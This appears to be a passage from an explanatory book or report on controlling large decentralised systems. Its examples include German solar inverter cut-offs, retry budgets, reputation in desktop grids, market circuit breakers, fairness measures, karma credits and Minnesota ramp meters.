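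Daniel Merkle, Martin Middendorf and Alexander Scheidler found such a case in *Swarm Controlled Emergence* (2007), a simulation study from organic computing. They started from how ants gather scattered items into heaps. In the standard model, ants wander at random over a grid. If f is the share of nearby cells that contain items, an unloaded ant picks up an item with probability (k₁/(k₁ + f))², and a loaded ant drops its item with probability (f/(k₂ + f))². With k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.3, an unloaded ant always picks up an isolated item. If half the nearby cells contain items, an unloaded ant picks one up about 3 percent of the time and a loaded ant drops its item 39 percent of the time, so heaps form.

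The researchers wanted to prevent the heaps without changing the ordinary ants, so they added control agents with different rules, designed to work against clustering. A large number of these agents prevented clustering, but a small number made it stronger than it was with no control agents.

One plausible explanation is that ordinary ants rarely remove items from a heap, so small heaps can last a long time. A few control agents loosen some of these items and drop them in the open. Ordinary ants soon pick them up and are more likely to come across a large heap than a small one, so the large heaps grow at the expense of the small ones. Once there are enough control agents, they scatter items faster than the ants can collect them.

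A cautious operator who introduces control gradually would start with a few control agents, see more clustering, and abandon a method that works in large numbers. An operator could also make the reverse mistake by relying on a good result from a simulation with many controlled parts when only a few can be deployed. A trial therefore has to include the share of controlled parts that the operator will have, as well as the smaller shares that the system will pass through as controllers are added or fall back to when some switch off.

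## Local rules, sanctions and emergency stops

An operator who can't command the parts can still alter what the whole system does by changing a rule that all parts follow, making access depend on good behaviour, or halting all activity when a measurement crosses a limit.

### The 50.2 hertz problem

The European power grid runs at 50 hertz. The frequency rises when power plants produce more than customers use, and falls when they produce less. Rules from 2005 and 2006 required every generator on Germany's low-voltage network, including rooftop solar plants, to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This makes sense for a single plant, because a high frequency means there is too much power. Michael Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys, which studied the problem, notes that solar power played a negligible role at the time.

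By 2011, there were so many solar plants that the rule had become dangerous. According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), plants with a total capacity of about 9 gigawatts (GW) could have switched off at the same moment on a sunny day. Döring gives a worst case of 14 GW. The European grid's reserves can cover a sudden loss of up to 3 GW, so a small surplus of power could have turned into a large shortage. The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European grid failure of 2006, when there was little solar power to lose.

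New plants could use safer settings from April 2011 and had to use them from January 2012. An ordinance that took effect on 26 July 2012 extended the change to existing plants. The text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), sets an order of preference for low-voltage plants:

1. The inverter, which converts a solar plant's current for the grid, reduces its output gradually as the frequency rises.
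2. If this would require a new inverter, the old one gets its own cut-off frequency between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz. Grid operators have to spread these frequencies evenly over the total capacity of the affected plants in their area.
3. If even this would require a new inverter, the plant keeps its old setting.

The ordinance lists 16 cut-off frequencies, 0.05 Hz apart. If 9 GW were spread evenly over them, about 0.56 GW would switch off at each step, well within the 3 GW reserve. Each step also removes part of the surplus, so the frequency may stop rising before the next step. Gradual reduction is smoother still. If inverters reduced their output by 40 percent per hertz, for example, a rise of 0.1 Hz would remove only 0.36 GW. Plants that have switched off must wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, so that they don't switch on and off repeatedly.

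Staggering works when the frequency is too high because each disconnection lowers the frequency and so protects the remaining plants. When the frequency is too low, each disconnection worsens the shortage and pushes the next plant towards its limit, much as each disconnection in the Iberian blackout raised the voltage for the others. BMWi describes such a risk at 49.5 Hz, where wind, biomass and other plants with a total capacity of 27 GW would have switched off. The ordinance therefore lowers the low-frequency cut-offs to 47.5 Hz instead of staggering them.

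Changing the rule took years because a technician had to visit most of the plants. Network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from a technical body of the German electrical engineering association, estimated that about 315,000 plants needed new settings. The work would take about three years, at 8,500 to 11,000 plants a month, and cost 65 to 175 million euros. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (August 2014) reported delays in retrofitting 90,000 medium-sized plants, which had been due by that May.

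Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk German grid stability even peak feed times* reports that gradual reduction has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already steadied the grid frequency in some cases. Much more now depends on these settings. German solar capacity grew from about 31 GW in 2012 to more than 100 GW by the end of 2024, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *The challenge of solar peaks* (2025).

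### Random delays, backoff and retry budgets

Computer programs cause a similar problem when they all react to an event at the same moment. Suppose a brief fault disconnects 2,400 programs from the server in the earlier retry example, which can handle 200 more requests a second than it normally receives. If each program reconnects after exactly five seconds, all 2,400 requests arrive at once. If each waits a random time of up to 20 seconds, about 120 requests arrive per second, which is within the server's spare capacity.

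With exponential backoff, a program waits longer after each failed attempt to reach a server, for example one second, then two, four and eight. The program can't measure how busy the server is, but its own failures are a rough indication. Programmers usually combine backoff with random delays. Otherwise, programs that failed at the same time would retry at the same time and collide again.

Backoff spreads retries over time but doesn't necessarily reduce their number. If every request still leads to one retry, the average load doubles, however long the programs wait.

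A retry budget limits the number directly, by allowing retries only up to a fraction b of new requests. By the earlier condition for a self-sustaining overload, this server can recover as long as

800·(1 + b) < 1,000

Any budget below 25 percent is small enough. With a budget of 10 percent, the load would be at most 880 requests a second, and the server would clear its queue about half a minute after the five-second pause that left it stuck before. But most failed requests wouldn't get a second attempt, so some users would see an error that a retry would have prevented.

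### Local rules compared with a central controller

The inverters and programs react only to what they can measure themselves, and no controller measures the whole system. In *Emergent Control*, Dittrich and Kreyssig (2011) use the title's term for a system whose local rules produce the desired behaviour of the whole, and compare it with feedback control by a central controller.

Their simplest example is a container in which the number of molecules, x, should stay at a target T. A feedback controller adds or removes molecules at a rate of

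k·(T − x)

Under local rules, new molecules appear at a constant rate k·T, and each existing molecule disappears at rate k. The number then changes at a rate of

k·T − k·x

The two formulas are identical, so an equation for the total can't show which method is better. Dittrich and Kreyssig therefore simulated individual molecules on a 100 by 100 grid. The target was 2,500 molecules at first and 5,000 later.

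The local rules reached the target almost immediately. The feedback controller took at least 20 steps to get close to the first target and then kept overshooting in both directions, more so when the target changed. But the local rules used far more operations. With k = 1, they erased every molecule at each step and created about 2,500 new ones, so they used about 5,000 operations a step just to stay at the first target. A smaller k would use fewer operations but correct errors more slowly.

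Dittrich and Kreyssig conclude that feedback control tends to use fewer resources but may become unstable in large, decentralised systems. They call their comparison "not convincing yet", with good reason. The local rules could act on every field of the grid, while the controller could add or remove molecules only at one edge. The molecules then had to spread by random movement, and this delay can make a controller overshoot, as a thermostat does when its reading is late. On the other hand, the comparison favours the controller by leaving out the resources needed for its measurements.

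Local rules also make it harder to change the goal. A designer may have to find new rules or settings and then distribute them to every part, as the German grid operators did, whereas a thermostat only needs a new set temperature. In another simulation, a program repeatedly picks three numbers at random from a population, copies the one furthest from their average with a small random change, and overwrites a randomly chosen number with the copy. The numbers form clusters, and a larger population forms more of them. No known formula gives how many clusters will form, so Dittrich and Kreyssig simulated populations of different sizes to find which size produces the number of clusters they want.

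### Reputation and access

Changed rules work only if the parts follow them. A program that retries immediately instead of backing off may get its answer sooner but make the others wait longer. An operator that can't inspect or change the programs can still make their access depend on how they behave.

In 2009, researchers in Augsburg and Hannover began a project on trust in systems of this kind. One of their examples was the Trusted Desktop Grid, in which computers with different owners process one another's tasks. An owner's job finishes sooner when many machines share it, but an owner who submits jobs and refuses everyone else's benefits without contributing. Kantert, Kauder and colleagues (2016) point out in *Detecting Colluding Attackers in Distributed Grid Systems* that nobody can assume good behaviour because the grid has no central authority.

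Reif, Anders and colleagues, in *Trustworthy Open Self-Organising Systems*, describe how agents, here the programs that act for the owners, build up trust:

1. Two agents agree on a task, at least implicitly.
2. Each compares the result with the agreement and records the experience.
3. Each turns its experiences into a trust value for the other, often between 0 and 1.
4. Each uses these values to choose its future partners.

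Agents can also combine their opinions of each other into reputations, which help them deal with strangers. Few agents will process jobs from an agent with a poor reputation.

This sanction can also damage the grid. Kantert, Edenhofer and colleagues write in *Defending Autonomous Agents Against Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems Using Norms* that trust can break down even when most participants behave well. An overload could cause this. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent's reputation is the share of recent requests it accepted, and agents refuse work from anyone below 0.5. Each agent can handle ten tasks an hour and normally receives eight. When demand rises to 25, every agent works at full capacity but accepts only 40 percent of requests, so every reputation falls to 0.4 and the agents refuse all of one another's work. Distrust sustains this metastable failure after demand returns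 to normal, because an agent that receives no acceptable requests can't improve its reputation.

Collusion can have a similar result. In a grid with 70 honest agents and 30 colluding ones, each agent might rate members of its own group 1 and members of the other group 0. If everyone rates everyone once, honest agents average about 0.7 and colluders 0.3. If each colluder submits every rating three times, an honest agent has 70 good ratings and 90 bad ones, an average of 0.44, while a colluder averages 0.56. With a threshold of 0.5, the grid excludes the honest majority. Counting only one rating per agent would prevent this, unless colluders can join under several names. Reif and colleagues describe another defence, in which an agent gives more weight to witnesses whose reports match its own experience.

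Normative control adds an observer and a controller for the whole desktop grid. A norm here is an explicit rule about expected behaviour, backed by a sanction or reward. In *Implementing an Adaptive Higher Level Observer in Trusted Desktop Grid*, Kantert, Scharf and colleagues (2014) monitor the grid through trust ratings, treating each participant as a black box. They also turn the rating rules hidden in the agents' programs into norms that agents can learn and that the controller can change during a disturbance.

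In the overload example, the observer would detect nearly all reputations falling at once, which is unlikely if only a few agents are cheating. The controller could then suspend the penalty for refusing work when a machine is full, and restore the earlier reputations. In the collusion example, the observer could check for a group whose members rate one another well and everyone else badly. The agents would still decide for themselves which work to accept.

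In simulations, Kantert, Edenhofer and colleagues found that their control loop reduced the effect of disturbances on performance and shortened recovery. In *Detecting and Isolating Inconsistently Behaving Agents*, the same group reports isolating such agents with a low failure rate. These results are encouraging, but they come from the group's own simulated grid, with attackers the group had programmed. Real participants can study the norms and do just enough to avoid a sanction. In the overload example, an agent that consistently accepts only 55 percent of requests keeps its access.

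Exclusion is also a poor sanction when the system needs the part. Reif and colleagues give the example of solar plants, which have low trust values because their output is hard to predict. Switching them off would waste cheap power. The researchers suggest dividing such a system into groups with a similar mix of reliable and unreliable plants, so that each group can balance its own errors.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

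Reputations take time to build, and some disturbances are over in minutes. An emergency stop can act on all parts at once. The best-known case in which one may have worked is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a staff report from two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length.

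At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 index of US shares. The company's program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when trading was heavy. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

Some firms buy and resell contracts within the day and so absorb short bursts of selling. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of this size. By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

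At that moment, the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It does this when executing a cascade of stop orders would move the price by more than 6 index points. A stop order is an instruction to trade automatically once the price reaches a set level. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price. The price stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to recover.

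CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. It has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the official report, quoted in *What caused flash crash* (Drum, 2010), says that selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared during those seconds. Buyers who had been too slow for the falling market may have used the time to enter orders. However, a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause, and the low prices might have attracted buyers anyway.

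The pause applied only to the E-mini futures. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels, even though the E-mini was recovering for much of that time.

### When traders can see the limit coming

A circuit breaker for a whole stock market usually has a published limit, so traders can see when the market is approaching it. US exchanges introduced one after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent, and ends for the day if it reaches 20 percent.

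In January 2016 China introduced its own circuit breaker, which halted trading when the market fell 5 percent and closed it for the rest of the day after a further fall of only two percentage points. It halted trading on 4 and 7 January, two of its first four days, and the authorities abolished it almost immediately.

The breaker may have helped trigger itself. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) had already shown in a theoretical model that traders who expect a halt may trade earlier, which can make prices move more. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares model markets with and without a breaker. Investors can't adjust their holdings during a halt, however much news arrives, so they want to hold fewer shares when it begins. They sell as the price nears the limit, and the price has to fall far enough to attract buyers.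 This "magnet effect" makes a halt more likely.

A simpler invented model shows how much this can matter. Let N be the fall in percent that bad news would cause without a breaker, F the actual fall, and L the limit. Suppose early selling starts three points before the limit, and each further point of fall causes enough of it to add half a point. Then, from that level on,

F = N + 0.5·[F − (L − 3)]

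With a 5 percent limit, news that would otherwise have caused a fall of 3.5 percent causes a fall of 5 percent and halts trading. With a 7 percent limit, the same news causes no early selling, and trading halts only after news that would otherwise have caused a fall of at least 5.5 percent.

A regulator who counted past falls of 5 percent would underestimate how often a 5 percent circuit breaker would stop trading, because those falls happened in a market without the breaker. Once traders know the limit, their expectation of a halt affects the price that the breaker measures, so the breaker becomes part of the system it was meant to control. Traffic forecasts create the same problem when drivers respond to them.

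Chen and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in E-mini futures trading from 2013 to 2020. According to Vereckey's summary in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, as the market got closer to the limit, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, further falls became more likely and trading increased. These patterns fit the model, but serious bad news can both bring a market close to its limit and make it volatile, so they are weaker evidence that the breaker itself was the cause.

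Other studies find no magnet effect. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short trading interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading gradually slowed before them. A short interruption may give traders less reason to rush, because they soon get another chance to sell.

The US circuit breaker stopped trading four times in ten days in March 2020, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the limit, while the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports higher volatility right after trading resumed, but also more buying of the worst-hit shares, and concludes that the halts helped to stabilise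 the market.

The magnet effect is a reason to design limits with traders' reactions in mind, but not necessarily to abolish them. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, recommends wider limits in markets where prices normally move more. By his reasoning, China should have a wider limit than the United States, but China set a narrower one. He also advises regulators to look for direct signs that trading is breaking down, since a large fall may only reflect bad news. He saw no obvious signs of breakdown before the halts of March 2020, so the market might have been fine without them.

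In the model, a circuit breaker may help investors overall when it prevents irrational speculation, but it does harm when it prevents people from reducing risks they can't afford. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in another theoretical model that the magnet effect is weaker when volatility triggers the halt instead of a price level.

The safeguard that paused the E-mini in 2010 already had some of these features. It responded to an imminent cascade of automatic orders rather than to the day's fall, and it reopened the market with an auction. Traders could learn to anticipate this kind of halt too, but they would have little reason to rush to sell before a five-second pause.

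## Fairness: who bears the cost of control

A controller can keep a system within its limits while placing the burden on the same people every time. Suppose a small grid can supply only eight of its ten households in the evening, so the operator disconnects two each day. The total load is acceptable whichever two it chooses. If it always chooses the same two, those households go without power every evening, but the record of total load looks the same as if all ten took turns. A safety analysis can miss this difference, which is why the DynaSoS roadmap also calls for value-based engineering.

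### Measuring how equal the shares are

Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation in Shared Computer Systems*, proposed an index for comparing shares. If xᵢ is the amount that participant i receives and n is the number of participants, the index is

(Σ xᵢ)² / (n·Σ xᵢ²)

Jain's fairness index equals 1 if everyone receives the same amount. If k of n participants receive equal amounts and the rest receive nothing, it equals k/n. On any one evening, eight of the ten households have power, so the index is 8²/(10·8), or 0.8. If the operator always disconnects the same two, the index for the year is also 0.8. If the households take turns, each has power on 292 of the 365 evenings, and the index for the year is 1.

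The result also depends on what one counts. If x stands for evenings without power, a single evening scores 0.2 instead of 0.8, because two households carry the whole burden. Jain and colleagues separate the choice of what should be equal from their formula, which only measures how equal the shares are. In a computer network, the quantity to equalise could be response speed, the amount of data per second, or the fraction of each user's demand that the network meets. Equal treatment can also mean unequal amounts. If one customer pays twice as much as another, dividing each share by the payment gives an index of 1 when the first customer gets two thirds of the total.

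### When the starting conditions decide who pays

In the household example, the operator chose whom to disconnect. Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues (2018), in *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles*, show that a feedback loop can favour some participants even though nobody chose them. Their loop has five steps:

1. The controller broadcasts one signal, such as a price, to all participants.
2. Each participant decides at random whether to use the resource, with a probability that depends on the signal.
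3. A sensor measures the total use, and a filter averages the latest readings.
4. The controller subtracts this average from the target to get the error.
5. It adjusts the signal, and the loop starts again.

The controller never measures what any single participant does.

Many industrial controllers have integral action, which means that they add up past errors. The common PI (proportional-integral) controller calculates its signal π from the error e by

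π(k) = π(k−1) + κ·[e(k) − α·e(k−1)]

where k counts the steps and the designer sets κ and α. Engineers like this rule because the signal keeps drifting until the errors average out to zero, so the total meets its target on average. But every new signal builds on the previous one, so the starting value never fades.

A system is ergodic, in the sense that matters here, if each participant's average use settles in the long run at a level that doesn't depend on how the system started. (Mathematicians call this stronger version unique ergodicity.) Fioravanti and colleagues simulated ten participants with a target of five users at a time. The first five mostly use the resource when the signal is high, and the other five when it is low. Their formulas give these probabilities:

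| Signal | Each of the first five uses it | Each of the other five uses it | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| well above 5 | 97% | 3% | 5 |
| between 1 and 5 | 2% | 3% | 0.25 |
| well below 1 | 2% | 98% | 5 |

The average error is zero in both the top and bottom rows, so the controller has nothing to correct in either. In 2,000 simulated runs, it held the total near five on average. But after 1,000 steps, whether a participant from the first group was using the resource still depended on the controller's initial state.

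This example is extreme because the two groups respond to the signal in opposite ways, but the theorem behind it applies more generally to participants with a limited number of options and calculations with rational numbers, as in a digital computer. The errors then come in steps of a fixed size, so the controller's stored sum can only move in such steps, and two runs whose sums start half a step apart can never converge. No controller with integral action can therefore make such a loop uniquely ergodic. The theorem doesn't show how much the participants' shares will differ, and in many systems the difference may be small. Fioravanti and colleagues admit that some of them had used integral action in a scheme for limiting the emissions of hybrid cars and had not expected the problem.

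They also prove that the influence of the starting conditions disappears if:

- The controller and the filter are stable, so that old errors fade. If each step keeps only 99 percent of the previous signal, for example, the starting value has less than 1 percent of its weight after 500 steps.
- Each participant's own behaviour is stable too.
- Every option keeps at least some minimum probability, whatever the signal.
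- The probabilities change smoothly with the signal.

If participants choose from a fixed list of options, they must also be able to get from any combination of choices to any other without falling into a fixed cycle.

Giving up integral action makes the total miss its target slightly, even on average. The conditions guarantee that shares are predictable, but not that they are equal. Shares are equal if all participants respond to the signal in the same way, because swapping two of them would change nothing and the system has only one long-run behaviour. If they respond differently, one group can do permanently better than another.

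Predictability is useful by itself, because contracts depend on it. An operator could offer each household a discount for accepting 73 evenings a year without power, but not if the number depended on the controller's state when it was switched on. *Predictability and Fairness in Load Aggregation and Operations of Virtual Power Plants* (2021) applies the same result to groups of electrical devices. *Predictability and Fairness in Social Sensing* (2020) warns that without ergodicity some participants may monopolise a resource.

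A rule that computers use to share internet connections has the desired property. Suppose two senders use 80 and 20 percent of a line. When the line is full, both halve their rates, to 40 and 10 percent, then increase them by equal amounts until the line is full again, at 65 and 35 percent. Each round halves the difference between them, so the next ends at 57.5 and 42.5 percent. *On Unique Ergodicity Of Coupled AIMD Flows* (2022) extends the ergodic property to several such systems that influence one another, under mild assumptions.

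### Pools that weigh several claims

People do not always consider equal shares fair. One household may need power for a medical device, another may have supplied solar power all afternoon, and a third may have lost power more often than anyone else. The computer scientist Jeremy Pitt and his colleagues design resource pools whose participants combine such claims. In *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, Pitt and Diaconescu base their design on the principles of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. Her third principle is that the people affected by the rules take part in changing them.

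Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Distributive Justice*, a lecture, explain how a pool can apply this principle. Each claim, such as need or contribution, gives points to every participant, and each claim has a weight. The participants then rank the claims. A claim that scores above average in this vote gains weight, and one that scores below average loses weight. In the lecture's example, three participants vote on three claims:

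| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points that A, B and C get from the claim | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| A's vote | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B's vote | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C's vote | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total vote | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

The average total is 6, so claim 1's weight falls, claim 3's rises, and claim 2's stays the same. Everyone here votes for the claim that gives them the most points. With equal weights, C was already ahead with 7 points, compared with 6 for B and 5 for A. The vote gives more weight to the claim that favours C and less to the one that favours A, so it increases the existing inequality. The pool needs at least one claim that reduces inequality, for instance by giving more points to whoever has received least so far.

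Pitt, Dídac Busquets and Sam Macbeth simulated pools of this kind in a 2014 paper. They found that allocations could look unfair in a single round and still be fair over a long series, as in the household rotation. The participants were programs, including some that cheated, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems* (Pitt, Busquets and Riveret, 2013) treats the distribution of resources as one of several connected kinds of justice that such systems need.

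### Credits that money can't buy

Voting on claims takes effort, and a pool may have no way to check who needs something most urgently. A road toll reveals urgency through willingness to pay, but it may deter a poor commuter with an important appointment and not a rich one with time to spare. Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues (2022), in *CARMA*, replace money with credits called karma, which nobody can buy or sell. They divide a congested stretch of road into a fast lane, which stays free of congestion, and a slow lane. The scheme then works as follows:

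1. Every commuter starts with the same number of credits.
2. Each day, commuters choose when to leave and how many of their credits to bid for the fast lane.
3. The highest bidders in each time slot get in, up to the lane's capacity, and a draw decides between equal bids at the limit. Everyone else takes the slow lane.
4. At the end of the day, the operator hands the credits it has collected back to the commuters. In the basic version, everyone gets the same number.

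*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes karma as a counter of giving and taking. In its simplest form, karma makes people take turns, and bidding lets them choose when to take theirs.

Suppose ten commuters compete for two fast places a day and each winner pays five credits. The operator collects ten credits and gives everyone one, so each commuter can take a fast trip every five days. A fixed rota would give them just as many fast trips, but on days someone else picked. With karma, they can save their credits for the days when being late would do the most harm. Anyone who exaggerates their urgency today has fewer credits left for a day when they really are in a hurry.

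In their mathematical model, Elokda and colleagues prove that commuters with different incomes have equal access and that every group is better off on average in the long run than without any scheme. In their simulations, karma reduced congestion almost as much as an ideal toll. But the model has a single bottleneck and commuters who bid skilfully. The researchers acknowledge that bidding is less intuitive and harder to put into practice than existing schemes. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) cites a later karma experiment, which can test how well people bid.

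Wealthy people may also get around the rules. When Chinese cities restricted driving by number plate, wealthy travellers bought extra cars. If an operator gave out karma credits per car, someone with two cars would receive twice as many as someone with one.

The scheme also includes a debatable judgement about need. Elokda and colleagues think urgency can't be compared between people, so they measure each commuter's urgency only against that person's own average. A nurse who has to be punctual every day therefore gets no more credits than an office worker who can usually come in late.

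### Minnesota's ramp-meter test

A simpler safeguard is to limit how much any one person has to bear. Minnesota adopted such a limit after an unusually large experiment with ramp meters, the traffic lights that let cars from a slip road onto a motorway a few at a time. The Minneapolis–St. Paul area had about 430 of them. Many drivers doubted that they were worth the wait, and in 2000 the state legislature ordered the transport department, MnDOT, to switch them off for a study.

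Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) reports the results. The consultants collected data on four motorway corridors for five weeks with the meters on, starting on 11 September 2000, and for five weeks during the shutdown, which lasted from 16 October to 8 December.

| Measure | Effect of switching the meters off |
|---|---|
| Motorway traffic volume | 9% lower |
| Motorway travel time at busy times | 22% longer, or 2.5 minutes on about nine miles |
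| Unpredictability of motorway travel time | 91% higher |
| Average wait on the slip road | from 2.3 minutes to almost none |
| Crashes on metered motorways at busy times | 476, up from 261; the season alone would have led to about 377 |

The meters helped traffic as a whole. Cambridge Systematics estimated their benefits at $40 million a year and their cost at $2.6 million. They saved drivers about 2.6 million hours of unexpected delays a year, but only about 25,000 hours of ordinary travel time.

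Not everyone gained from the meters. The average wait of 2.3 minutes used up nearly all of the 2.5 minutes saved on a nine-mile trip. If the saving grows in proportion to distance, a driver going 18 miles saved 2.7 minutes after the wait, while one going 3 miles lost about 1.5 minutes. Only 54 percent of travellers in the test corridors regularly met a working meter, and the others could use the faster motorway without waiting. *Ramp Meters on Trial* found the same pattern on one of the region's motorways, where metering helped trips of more than three exits and hurt shorter ones. Cambridge Systematics also list the disadvantage to people who live near city centres as a possible drawback of ramp meters.

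The shutdown raised support for modifying the system from about 60 to 70 percent among drivers surveyed in the test corridors. Support for restoring it unchanged fell from about 20 to 10 percent, and support for leaving it off stayed at about 20 percent. MnDOT first shortened the meters' operating hours and made the lights change faster. In 2002, it introduced a new control system, described in MnDOT's *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study*. The system was meant to limit waits to four minutes on local slip roads and two minutes on ramps between motorways. State law prescribes the four-minute limit, according to MnDOT (2009), and the Star Tribune's *Early adopter* reported that it still applied when the meters turned 50.

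The limit reduces what a controller can do for the motorway. If 40 cars are waiting on a slip road, the meter has to release ten a minute to keep the last driver's wait to four minutes. Three such slip roads release 30 cars a minute, even if the motorway can absorb only 20. Early evaluations found this kind of loss. *Improving Minnesota's Stratified Ramp Control Strategy* reports that the new system worked well overall but that the maximum wait compromised motorway performance. *Evaluation and Improvement of the Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm Through Microscopic Simulation* found that, in simulations, the new system produced much shorter queues and delays on the slip roads than the old one, and motorway traffic still moved faster than without meters.

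Drivers seem to have accepted the gentler ramp metering. U.S. DOT's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) reports that support for shutting the meters down completely fell from 21 percent in 2000 to about 14 percent in 2001, before the formal limits. Motorway speeds fell by 5 to 10 percent over the same period, according to U.S. DOT, though growing traffic may have contributed.

### Where fair principles conflict

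Zhang and Levinson, in *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters*, note that minimising total travel time gives the most efficient metering but also the least equitable. They propose minimising a weighted total instead. Suppose one plan makes one driver wait ten minutes and another not at all, while a second plan makes both wait six. The first plan has the lower total, 10 minutes against 12. But if each wait is weighted by its own length, and so squared, the second plan is better, 72 against 100. The weights determine how much extra waiting the group accepts to spare the driver who is worst off, and no one can work out the right amount from traffic data.

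Need and contribution also complicate the choice of whom to disconnect. An operator who goes by need would keep a household with a medical device connected even when the rota says it is that household's turn to lose power. Rewarding contribution protects the household with solar panels, which may also be the richest. Disconnecting the two largest users might leave enough power for everyone else, but those users could be the two largest families.

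Applying a fair rule within each part of a system doesn't guarantee fairness across the whole system either. Suppose two of the ten households are on one power line and eight on another, and each line's controller disconnects one of its households every evening, in strict rotation. Within each line, Jain's index is 1 in the long run. But the two households on the first line lose power every second evening, while the other eight lose it only every eighth. The index for all ten is 0.97 if one counts evenings with power, but 0.64 if one counts evenings without. Neither controller has the information needed to detect the difference between the lines.

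Rules based on need or demand also reward people for misreporting. If two households each need 40 units and only 60 are available, each gets 30 when power is divided in proportion to demand. If one claims to need 80, it gets 40 and its honest neighbour gets 20. The operator can check some claims, such as a doctor's certificate for a medical device, but checking takes time and intrudes on privacy. Karma avoids the checks by making households worse off if they exaggerate, and a rota avoids them by ignoring need.

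### Who should choose, and where people can complain

Engineers can calculate what each measure of fairness would do, but this gives them no special authority to choose one. The people who live with the consequences should choose, either directly, as in Ostrom's third principle, or through a public body that answers to them. There is also a practical reason to let them choose. Most of the interventions described so far depend on cooperation, and *Equity in environmental governance*, a study of jointly managed marine areas by Gurney, Mangubhai and colleagues, notes that people who feel unfairly treated cooperate less.

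But a vote alone isn't enough, because eight of the ten households could vote to disconnect the other two every evening. Households therefore need some protection that the majority can't vote away, such as a limit of 100 evenings a year without power for any household. The operator could still spare the household with the medical device, because the other nine would each lose power on about 81 evenings a year. This limit is an invariant for each household, just as a maximum load is an invariant for the grid.

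Limits also make it easier for people to complain. Someone harmed by a collective outcome often can't identify a decision to challenge. The controller that Fioravanti and colleagues studied sends everyone the same signal, and customers who overpay because pricing programs have learned not to compete may find no agreement between the sellers. Legal rights often apply to individual decisions. The EU's data protection law, for example, lets people contest certain automated decisions about them, which helps little if no such decision exists. If the limit is four minutes, a driver who has waited six has a simpler case, because she doesn't have to prove which other cars caused the queue.

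To use a limit, people need a record of how the system has treated them, and a controller that measures only totals doesn't keep one. Each household's own meter could store the number of evenings without power, and the operator would see it only if the household complained. People also need somewhere to take a complaint, and Ostrom's principles include a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. Minnesota's drivers had no limit to appeal to in 2000 and had to go through the legislature. Streets.mn's *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014) reports that MnDOT had resisted outside analysis and, when threatened with a shutdown, commissioned three university studies that would have left the meters running.

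MnDOT ran all the meters, so it was clearly accountable for them. In a system of systems, however, every owner may be able to show that its own part followed the rules, as with the two power lines. Before connecting their parts, the owners therefore need to agree which organisation will measure the combined burden on each person, hear complaints and pay compensation.

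## Dependability: what can be guaranteed

People who rely on a system need assurance about the whole service, but most engineering guarantees cover only individual parts. This gap is widest when the parts have different owners and keep changing.

### Five attributes and a chain of causes

Engineers mostly use the vocabulary that Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* in 2004. They define the five attributes of dependability as follows:

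- Availability is readiness for correct service.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.
- Integrity is the absence of improper changes to the system.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications.

A system can do well on one attribute of dependability and badly on another. A server that drops out for one second in every minute is available 98 percent of the time, but it is useless for a job that needs an hour without interruption. A server that runs for 350 days and then takes 15 days to repair is available only 96 percent of the time, yet it would finish almost any such job. Improving one attribute can also worsen another. A driverless car that stops whenever it is uncertain may be safer for its passengers, but it is less available and blocks the road for everyone else.

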